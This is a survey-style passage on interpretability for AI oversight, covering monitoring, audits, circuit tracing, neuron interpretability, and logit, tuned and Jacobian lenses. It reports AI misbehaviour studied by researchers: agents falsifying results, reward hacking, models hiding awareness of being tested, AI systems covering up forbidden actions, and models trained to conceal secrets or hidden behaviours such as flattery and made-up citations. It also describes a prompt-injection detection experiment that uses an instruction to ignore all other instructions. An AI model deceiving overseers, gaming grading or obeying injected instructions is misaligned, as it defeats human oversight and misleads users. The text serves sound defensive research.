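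After repairing the grader and retraining, they run the agent 3,000 times and see no falsified results. If the agent still falsified results with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is below 5% for any $p$ above about 0.1%. So they can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, but only for jobs like the ones in the test. An agent that does 100,000 such jobs a day could still falsify up to 100 of them.

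To do better, researchers would need to know that their explanation is complete. An explanation of a behaviour is complete over a set of inputs if nothing it omits could change the behaviour by more than a stated amount on any of them. Completeness is much harder to establish than anything else in this example, because researchers can demonstrate a representation, a cause or a mechanism by finding it, but to demonstrate completeness they have to show that they have missed nothing that matters. They could do this with a proof, or get much weaker evidence by planting similar flaws in other models and measuring how often the method misses them.

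### Matching understanding to tasks

| Oversight task | What the overseer needs | What the overseer can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Content: a state that reliably accompanies the bad behaviour | Causes, mechanism and training history |
| Audit before release | Content, and causal tests of anything suspicious; comparison with an earlier version helps | A full mechanism |
| Investigation after an incident | Causal role, and what training changed if the aim is to prevent a repeat | Mechanisms unrelated to the decisions in question |
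| Prediction in new situations | Mechanism, or causal findings that hold up across very varied situations | An account of parts that those situations don't use |
| Assurance that a flaw is absent | Completeness for that flaw | Only what provably cannot affect the flaw |

Monitoring is the oversight task that requires the least understanding. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task. The researchers built probes that detect the signal in real time. Such a probe can work even if the signal is only a by-product, as long as the signal and the behaviour keep occurring together. Further training could change that, so the developer has to keep checking the probe against new examples.

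An audit needs more, because a suspicious state might be harmless. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that turns activations into written explanations. Researchers used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The method's training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods. They needed to know what the model believed and whether the belief mattered, but not every step in how it formed that belief.

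Mechanism starts to matter when the task is to predict a model's behavior in new situations. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A researcher who tested such a model only on anglers' photographs could find an internal state that tracks "fish" almost perfectly, show that it drives the output, and still be wrong about how the model would classify a fish in the sea. A model may also use steps that nobody would guess. A small transformer trained on modular addition (adding and keeping only the remainder, as on a clock) used a Fourier transform, where a person would add and carry.

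In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he sees no realistic way to understand enough for the robust guarantees some people want. This should lower our expectations for assurance, the last row of the table, but it hardly changes them for the first three rows.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

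For years the most ambitious goal in the field was to reverse-engineer whole networks. Sharkey and colleagues divide that job into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing this goal directly. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and track its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals with future ones. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to find it.

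The team gave several reasons. It was disappointed with the results of ambitious work, including its own. When researchers disable one component, later ones often compensate, which makes causal experiments hard to interpret. An agent's behaviour also depends on many runs through the network, with random choices and tool outputs in between, so explaining a single run accounts for very little of that behaviour. Models had also started to show behaviours worth studying for their own sake, such as scheming and awareness of being tested.

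The team's experience with sparse autoencoders seems to have influenced it strongly. It worked on them for much of 2024, and judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what the remaining error contained. Practical tests were more informative. The researchers had expected probes built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, including representations of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing.

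In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, which Google DeepMind uses as its main example, the best method for suppressing the model's awareness of being tested was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. It worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing. This is a good reason to try simple methods first, but it is weaker evidence about how best to find a problem nobody suspects, because the model had openly said that it might be in a test.

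Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by splitting them into interpretable components. It now concentrates more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science. Lindsey attributes the change more to a growing need for interpretability in safety work than to disappointment with the earlier approach. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of these incidents often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

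Some readers of Google DeepMind's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the change would make the field miss its most important discoveries. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce benefits within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce risk substantially even if they never solve the whole problem. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more narrowly that if interpretability has to beat simpler black-box methods on every task, the research that survives will be whatever outperformed those methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

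The narrower objection is more convincing, but it depends on the choice of tasks. Google DeepMind allows for tasks that test understanding directly, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. An explanation that gets such predictions right is useful even if it improves no other score. The post describes full reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and does not call for an end to it. The dispute is mostly over how many people should work on it and whether they should have to show results along the way.

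The stakes also affect whether the ambitious programme is worth funding. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written of the possibility of understanding the inner workings of AI systems before models become overwhelmingly powerful. People who think safety will eventually require guarantees have reason to keep funding the programme even if it is unlikely to succeed, since monitoring and audits can't provide them. But there is less reason to do so for those who expect the decisive years to come soon.

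### What circuit tracing has shown

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is still the best demonstration that researchers can recover real mechanisms from a commercial model. The team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They trained a substitute for its MLP neurons, consisting of 30 million features that are each active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added an "error node" wherever the substitute failed to match the original. They could then draw an attribution graph, which shows how features contributed to one another and to the output. They removed minor features, grouped similar ones, and tested the resulting explanation by changing activations in the original model.

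In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features leading to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity fell in the "Texas" features but stayed about the same in features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the two-step route.

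In another experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise and find a rhyme only at the end. Intervening at the line break changed the second line's last word, while intervening at other positions had no effect. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model wasn't planning or the features didn't capture it.

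These mechanisms are real, and the evidence for them is much stronger than a plausible story. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful cases capture a small fraction of what the model does. Their graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. Some of their interventions are also guaranteed to agree with the graph, because the procedure holds earlier activations at set values. They consider changes in the model's output the most important check.

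Each graph explains the response to one prompt. Graphs could be very useful after an incident, if investigators can narrow a long transcript to a few decisive moments. They are much less suited to predicting what a model will do across millions of tokens of agent work, and even less to showing that a flaw is absent.

### Whether single neurons are interpretable

Circuit tracing needs a substitute model because researchers had decided that neurons were the wrong parts to study. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with two neurons, one that responds to French text and another that is "polysemantic" because it responds to six unrelated sequences of words. Later that year, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

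Superposition was the leading explanation for why single neurons respond to several concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. "Dog" is 0.5 on the first neuron and 0 on the second, while "apple" is 1 and 0.5. "Dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple", but this does little harm if they rarely occur together. On this view, the mixture of concepts in any one neuron is largely arbitrary, so researchers have to recover the underlying features before they can study anything else.

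In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its own evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped gather some of that evidence. The most famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In another well-known example, a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata found no later neurons that read the combination.

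The essay's experiments on image models are more persuasive than its reinterpretation of single neurons. The researchers who first studied InceptionV1's last layer could make sense of almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car where a larger network would have a neuron for each. Under superposition, we would instead expect a smaller network to pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

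The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

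The danger is that, with enough ingenuity, one can find a connection between almost any two things. Cammarata says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included, and advises against treating them as precise. Predictions are a better test than labels, and the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides some. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Another model, given only a description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

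Random text is an easy comparison, though, because a description such as "mentions of Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds to mountain states in general. Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each token raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

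The replies to Goodfire range from technical criticism to dismissal. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, just as a person can know most of the words in a language and have read almost none of its books.

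inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the claim about weak activations on 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear description, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model chose one word. Someone, or more likely another AI system, has to summarise them, and the summary can leave out something important.

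*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies that the choice of test texts matters. If interpretability is meant to anticipate problems, explanations have to work on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), on nonsense, and on patterns that a model first meets in its prompt. A suitable test is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A 2.9% rise in average loss doesn't show this, because a rare but dangerous behaviour could depend on weak activations and barely affect the average.

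*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides independent support for using neurons as units of analysis. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but adds the word "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases sampled. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

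Neurons are therefore probably much more interpretable than most researchers believed in 2023. Superposition still occurs in the residual stream, because a large model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so their outputs must overlap there. Interpretable neurons also don't help with most of the other obstacles that Google DeepMind listed, such as components compensating for one another and agents acting over many steps.

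Working with neurons may let researchers skip training a substitute model and start the tasks in the table sooner. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that training had added. Google DeepMind asks for this kind of result, and here it came from neurons, which many researchers had given up on.

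Assurance is not yet possible, even on Cammarata's numbers. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. If 2–4% of these poles cannot be explained, as in Qwen3-32B, that leaves roughly 50,000 to 110,000 unexplained. To rule out a hidden behaviour, an auditor would have to show that none of them takes part in it, and would then still have to account for the attention heads.

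## The logit lens and the tuned lens

Reading a model neuron by neuron produces more descriptions than anyone can go through. A cheaper approach is the logit lens, which reads an intermediate state $h$ in the model's own vocabulary:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ its unembedding matrix. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the few highest. The method needs no training and no labelled examples.

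Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write out what the lens ignores. If $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the stream, the model's actual logits are

$$W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

and the logit lens replaces the whole sum with zero. It shows what the model would predict if its remaining layers added nothing.

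### GPT-2 and why the method works at all

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 48 layers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and then good guesses, often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. When the text broke off at "an aut", intermediate layers suggested "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive". After "model with 175" they suggested "million", and the model ended up predicting a comma. (The correct word was "billion".)

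One test prompt included a statement that when people say "plasma" they sometimes mean a state of matter, followed by "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached the top of the lens's readings only in the very last layers. The model must have kept the word in a form the lens did not show at that position. nostalgebraist warned from the start that the activations probably also held information that nobody could read as scores over tokens.

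It is a little surprising that the logit lens works, because a model could do the same computation while rotating the stream at every layer, and the lens would then return nonsense. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why trained models tend not to do this. Layers only add to the stream, so leaving the coordinates alone is easiest to learn. Developers also usually train with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. For example, ten changes of 0.1 have a total squared size of 0.1, compared with 1 for a single change of 1.

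These are only tendencies, and GPT-2 turned out to be an easy case.

### Scoring one component at a time

The first section split the logit for one token into contributions from each component. The same can be done for the whole vocabulary at once. If $c_k$ is the output of component $k$, and we handle the normalisation factor $r$ as before,

$$W_U\,\frac{h}{r} = \sum_k \frac{W_U\,c_k}{r}$$

Each term on the right is a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens at a given layer gives the sum of the terms up to that layer, while direct logit attribution gives each term separately.

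Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, whose rows in $W_U$ are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome", and let $r$ be 1. The embedding contributes (0.5, 0.5), a head adds (2, −1) and an MLP block adds (0, 1). The final state is (2.5, 0.5), so "Paris" leads by 2 and gets about 88% of the probability. The head added 3 to that lead, the MLP block subtracted 1, and the embedding had no effect on it. Applying softmax to one component's scores does not give that component's prediction, because the model applies softmax only to the total.

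As before, the scores measure only direct effects. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that correcting them with a tuned lens (explained below) doesn't remove this limitation.

A component can also score highly without being a good place to intervene. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) used trained lenses to look for toxic words in six kinds of location inside Llama 3 8B, then subtracted a "toxicity" direction at each. MLP outputs showed the least toxic vocabulary, yet intervening there reduced toxic text the most. MLP inputs looked very toxic, and intervening there made the text worse. Across the six kinds of location, the rankings for visible toxicity and for how well the intervention worked had a correlation of −0.43. Six is too few to make much of that number, but the MLP results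 show that finding toxic words in a location doesn't mean toxic behaviour can be fixed there.

### The next token and the concept in use

If a lens ranks "basketball" first, the model may be about to write that word, or it may be using the idea of basketball to work out something else. The lens may also just be showing the token the model was given. Belrose and colleagues found that this token was often the top reading in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models from 2022.

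In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda explains the difference with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model retrieves facts about the man, including basketball and Chicago, before the prompt shows which fact is relevant. "Basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word there, so a lens built to show next-token predictions should miss it, but sometimes the lens shows it anyway. Nanda explains that the model does predict "basketball" as the next word in other sentences. If it represents the sport with the same direction in both situations, the row for "basketball" in the unembedding matrix will pick it up.

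The logit lens detects a concept to the extent that the model's internal direction for the concept aligns with the unembedding direction for its word. Some concepts have no single word. Many models also split numbers into digits, so when a model computes "twenty-two" as an intermediate result, there is no single token for the lens to show. The lens also largely misses information in directions that the unembedding matrix barely amplifies.

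An auditor who sees a suspicious word in a lens reading should first check whether the model writes it in the next few tokens. If it doesn't, the auditor can swap the concept for another one inside the model and see whether the later answer changes. Without such a test, the word is only a hint about what the model might be doing.

### When layers use different coordinates

The most serious failure of the logit lens is that it can be confidently wrong. Take the two-token vocabulary again and ignore normalisation. In a middle layer the state is (0, 2). The lens computes logits of 0 for "Paris" and 2 for "Rome", which gives "Rome" a probability of

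$$\frac{e^2}{e^0 + e^2} \approx 88\%$$

But suppose the later layers of this model rotate every state a quarter turn clockwise. The state (0, 2) becomes (2, 0), and the model predicts "Paris" with a probability of 88%. The middle state contained everything needed to predict "Paris", but the lens decoded it as if it were already in the final layer's coordinates.

Adding a fixed correction of (2, −2) to the middle state would repair this reading. It would not repair the others. A middle state of (−2, 0) rotates to (0, 2), which means "Rome", and it needs a correction of (2, 2). A matrix handles both cases:

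$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Real models have milder versions of both problems. Belrose and colleagues could get nothing interpretable out of GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. They also measured how far the lens's average output was from the model's average output, using KL divergence:

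$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log_2 \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

This measure is zero when the two distributions are the same. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits, so the lens's average probabilities for the tokens the model typically predicts were too low by a factor of roughly 16 to 32. By the same measure, the smallest and largest of the open Pythia models compared, which differ 75-fold in size, were only 0.0068 bits apart.

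They trace the errors to two causes. Later layers may add something whose average is far from zero, which the logit lens leaves out, and the directions in which states vary drift from layer to layer, often changing sharply at the end. The problem persists in newer models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports uninterpretable logit-lens readings in earlier layers of Claude models, which is one reason its researchers developed the Jacobian lens.

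### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues fix both problems by learning a correction for each layer $\ell$. It consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, and together these form an affine map:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

In the example with the rotation, $A_\ell$ would be the matrix above and $b_\ell$ would be zero. Training leaves the model itself untouched and adjusts only the map, so as to minimise the average divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's reading:

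$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell))\big]$$

The map starts as the logit lens and trains for 250 steps on about 65 million tokens. Its training target is the model's own prediction rather than the actual next token, so learning facts the model doesn't know would not reduce its loss.

Across the Pythia models and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer. It also gave a better estimate of how hard an example is. Belrose and colleagues counted the layers Pythia 12B needed before its top guess stopped changing, and compared this with how late in training the model had settled on its answer. The two should be positively correlated, and with the tuned lens they were on all 11 reported tasks, more strongly than with the logit lens on 8 of them. On a task about spotting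 duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

A lens that predicts better doesn't always give more interpretable readings. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the states that language models compute for pieces of images, and measured how many readings were interpretable. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one combination of language model and image encoder, and did worse on the other three.

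The number of trainable parameters used to be another drawback. In a model of width 8,192, each $A_\ell$ has about 67 million. Pettyjohn and colleagues restrict the correction to a matrix of rank at most 64, which cuts that number by 98.4%. This let them train 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, covering attention and MLP blocks as well as the residual stream.

### Detecting prompt injection

The best-known safety application of the tuned lens is detecting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model has to process. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore all others and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they used the tuned lens to record the probability of every answer option at every layer. They then trained standard outlier detectors on normal prompts only and tested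 whether these flagged the prompts with the injected instruction.

They report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The tuned lens with the better of the two detectors scored 1.00 on five of the nine tasks. The logit lens with the same detector scored 1.00 on one of those five tasks and between 0.61 and 0.79 on the other four.

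A simpler method matched the tuned lens's score of 1.00 on all five of those tasks and clearly beat it on two of the remaining four. It measures how far the raw state at the middle layer lies from the states on normal prompts, without translating anything into words.

The advantage over the logit lens also mostly disappeared when Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and two sizes of Llama 3. On the same five tasks, the plain logit lens averaged between 0.995 and 0.999, and their trained lens averaged 0.997 throughout. They conclude that the large gap was probably specific to Pythia. The trained lens did help on some harder tasks at 70 billion parameters. For example, it scored 0.80 against 0.68 on a set of easy science questions. Across all ten tasks in the replication, the trained lens was slightly ahead at 70 billion parameters and slightly behind at 8 billion.

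Both experiments used nearly the same sentence in every attack, and an ordinary text filter would catch it. They show that a crude injection disturbs a model's intermediate predictions. Testing whether a lens adds anything beyond reading the text would require varied attacks that a text monitor misses.

### What a learned map infers

A tuned lens can show a word that the model has not yet worked out. Its training objective makes this likely. For any given state $h$, the reading that minimises the average divergence is the average of the model's final predictions over all the contexts in which that state occurs:

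$$q^*(t \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{final}}(t) \mid h\big]$$

An affine map can only approximate this, but training pushes it in that direction. Suppose a middle state represents "France" and nothing else, because attention has not yet brought in the question. If the model's final output is "Paris" in 70% of such contexts, "French" in 20% and "euro" in 10%, the ideal tuned lens assigns 70% to "Paris". It does so even when the question is about currency and the model outputs "euro" without any city appearing in the computation, because the lens has learned that a state representing France usually leads to "Paris".

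In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda describes a limitation of fitted maps in general. A regression from middle to final states picks up correlated concepts that later layers would compute, but we want to know what the residual stream contains at the middle layer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, experiments confirm that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

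Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. This is good evidence that the lens isn't reading noise. But the "France" direction would also pass the test, since removing it would change both the lens's "Paris" and the model's answer. The test therefore can't show that the lens's word correctly describes the information, only that the model uses that information too.

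The smaller lenses of Pettyjohn and colleagues give another reason for caution. In GPT-2, the correction that an unrestricted lens learns is spread over far more than 64 directions, so the best approximation with 64 keeps only 59% of its squared size. Yet a lens restricted to 64 directions from the start of training comes within 7% of the unrestricted lens's divergence at the final layer. Quite different maps can therefore predict the output about equally well, and we shouldn't take any one of them as a description of how the model gets from a middle layer to its answer.

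This matters most to an auditor when a model is hiding something. If the model's final output always leaves out a secret, a lens trained to match that output is likely to leave it out too. Training the lens on the base model and applying it to the fine-tuned one might avoid this problem. Belrose and colleagues found that lenses transfer well between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but they tested an ordinary chat model with nothing to conceal.

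### Secrets that models are trained to keep

The plain logit lens doesn't have this incentive, and researchers have used it on models that conceal things. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a game modelled on Taboo. Each version gives hints about its own secret word but never says it, even when a player guesses correctly. The word never appeared in the training data, so the model had to infer it from example hints.

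With the logit lens, the secret word often showed up in middle-to-late layers, especially at tokens such as "a" and "the", where a noun could well come next. The researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole response, left out words the model had actually written, and took the highest-scoring tokens as guesses. They made ten attempts per model:

| Method | Models whose secret was found at least once in ten attempts | Success rate over all attempts |
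|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's answer with "My secret word is", after three turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55% | 35% |

The 75% figure is for five guesses at a time, so it isn't directly comparable with results for methods that get one. With one guess, the lens did much better than asking the model for the secret, but much worse than guessing from its hints. Cywiński and colleagues point out that guessing from hints is unlikely to work on a model that conceals a goal, because such a model would have no reason to give hints. They also think the task suits the logit lens, because each secret is a single token.

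*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up later that year, gave the white-box methods a harder test. It added a model that follows an encoded instruction and one that acts on knowledge of the user's gender while denying that it has any. A smaller language model had to guess the secret, with or without help from each method. On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved its guesses in most settings. The same information taken from the original model, which had not been trained on the secret, generally didn't help, so the improvement came from information about the secret rather than lucky guessing.

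But starting the model's answer for it, or having it write the user's next message, worked better. These black-box methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the two new kinds of model. When the auditor asked outright for the secret, the models could refuse without representing it internally, so there was often nothing in the activations for a lens to find.

In an earlier draft of this study, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made white-box methods look unrealistically good, so for the final version they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. The models in the table were also trained only on the game, so their logit-lens results may be too high for the same reason.

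*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) again used probes and the logit lens to check that Taboo models represent the word they refuse to say. Newer tools, however, are better than the lens at extracting the word. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This oracle beat the logit lens and every other white-box method on all three kinds of secret, and matched or beat the best black-box method on two. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) later compared methods for extracting secret words. An activation oracle scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.73 for an agent that looks up similar activations in a stored collection and 0.51 for a sparse autoencoder.

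A secret word is very easy to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a real audit, using 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. The behaviours include flattering users, making up citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one additional tool. With chat alone, it identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best tool, in which another model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The logit lens helped little on any type of model.

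In that experiment, the investigator received layer 50 readings on 50 generic prompts, and only at positions where the readings differed a lot from the final output. Many of the behaviours appear only in particular situations, so generic prompts may never have triggered them. No single word identifies a habit such as flattery, so an investigator has to guess the pattern from loosely related tokens. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of these tools. Until someone shows this, the logit lens is best treated as a first check that takes very little compute and is most likely to help when the hidden content is a word.

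## The Jacobian lens and what it shows in audits

The logit lens reads every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one. The tuned lens corrects for this, but because it is trained to predict the model's final output, it tends to miss the intermediate steps. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), meant to avoid both problems, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change to an intermediate state affects what the model writes at that point and later. They also used it to audit several Claude models.

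### How the lens works

Suppose we raise one entry of a middle-layer state by 0.01 and, after the remaining layers run, one entry of the final state has risen by 0.02, a ratio of 2. The Jacobian matrix contains this ratio for every pair of middle and final entries, taken in the limit of very small changes. Multiplying it by any small change in the middle state gives the resulting change in the final state. Attention also carries the effect to later positions, so there is one Jacobian for the current position and another for each later one.

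On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes two things: what a state generally disposes the model to say, and what the model happens to be using it for. In an invented example, we nudge the state towards "spider" in four prompts about an unnamed animal and record how three logits change:

| Question in the prompt | "spider" | "eight" | "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| How many legs does it have? | +1 | +2 | 0 |
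| Is it an insect? | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| Does it spin webs? | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| Average | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |

The nudge makes the model slightly more likely to say "spider" on every prompt. Averaging cancels out its effects on "no" because the right answer depends on the question, and shrinks its effect on "eight" because only one question is about legs. If only one prompt in 1,000 were about legs, the average effect on "eight" would be 0.002.

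Gurnee and colleagues average over every starting position $t$, every position $t'$ from there to the end of the text, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining data:

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\sum_{t' \ge t}\frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $p$ stands for the passage and $N$ for the number of terms in the sum. There is one such matrix per layer. To read a state, they let the matrix stand in for all the remaining layers and then apply the model's usual final steps:

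$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The result is a score for every token, and researchers look at the highest-scoring tokens. If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. With as few as 10 passages, the Jacobian lens is better at finding intermediate concepts than the logit and tuned lenses.

The J-lens scores show what the model could go on to put into words. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognise danger, points out that the scores are not predictions of the next token. Through most of the network, the J-lens predicts the next token less well than even the logit lens.

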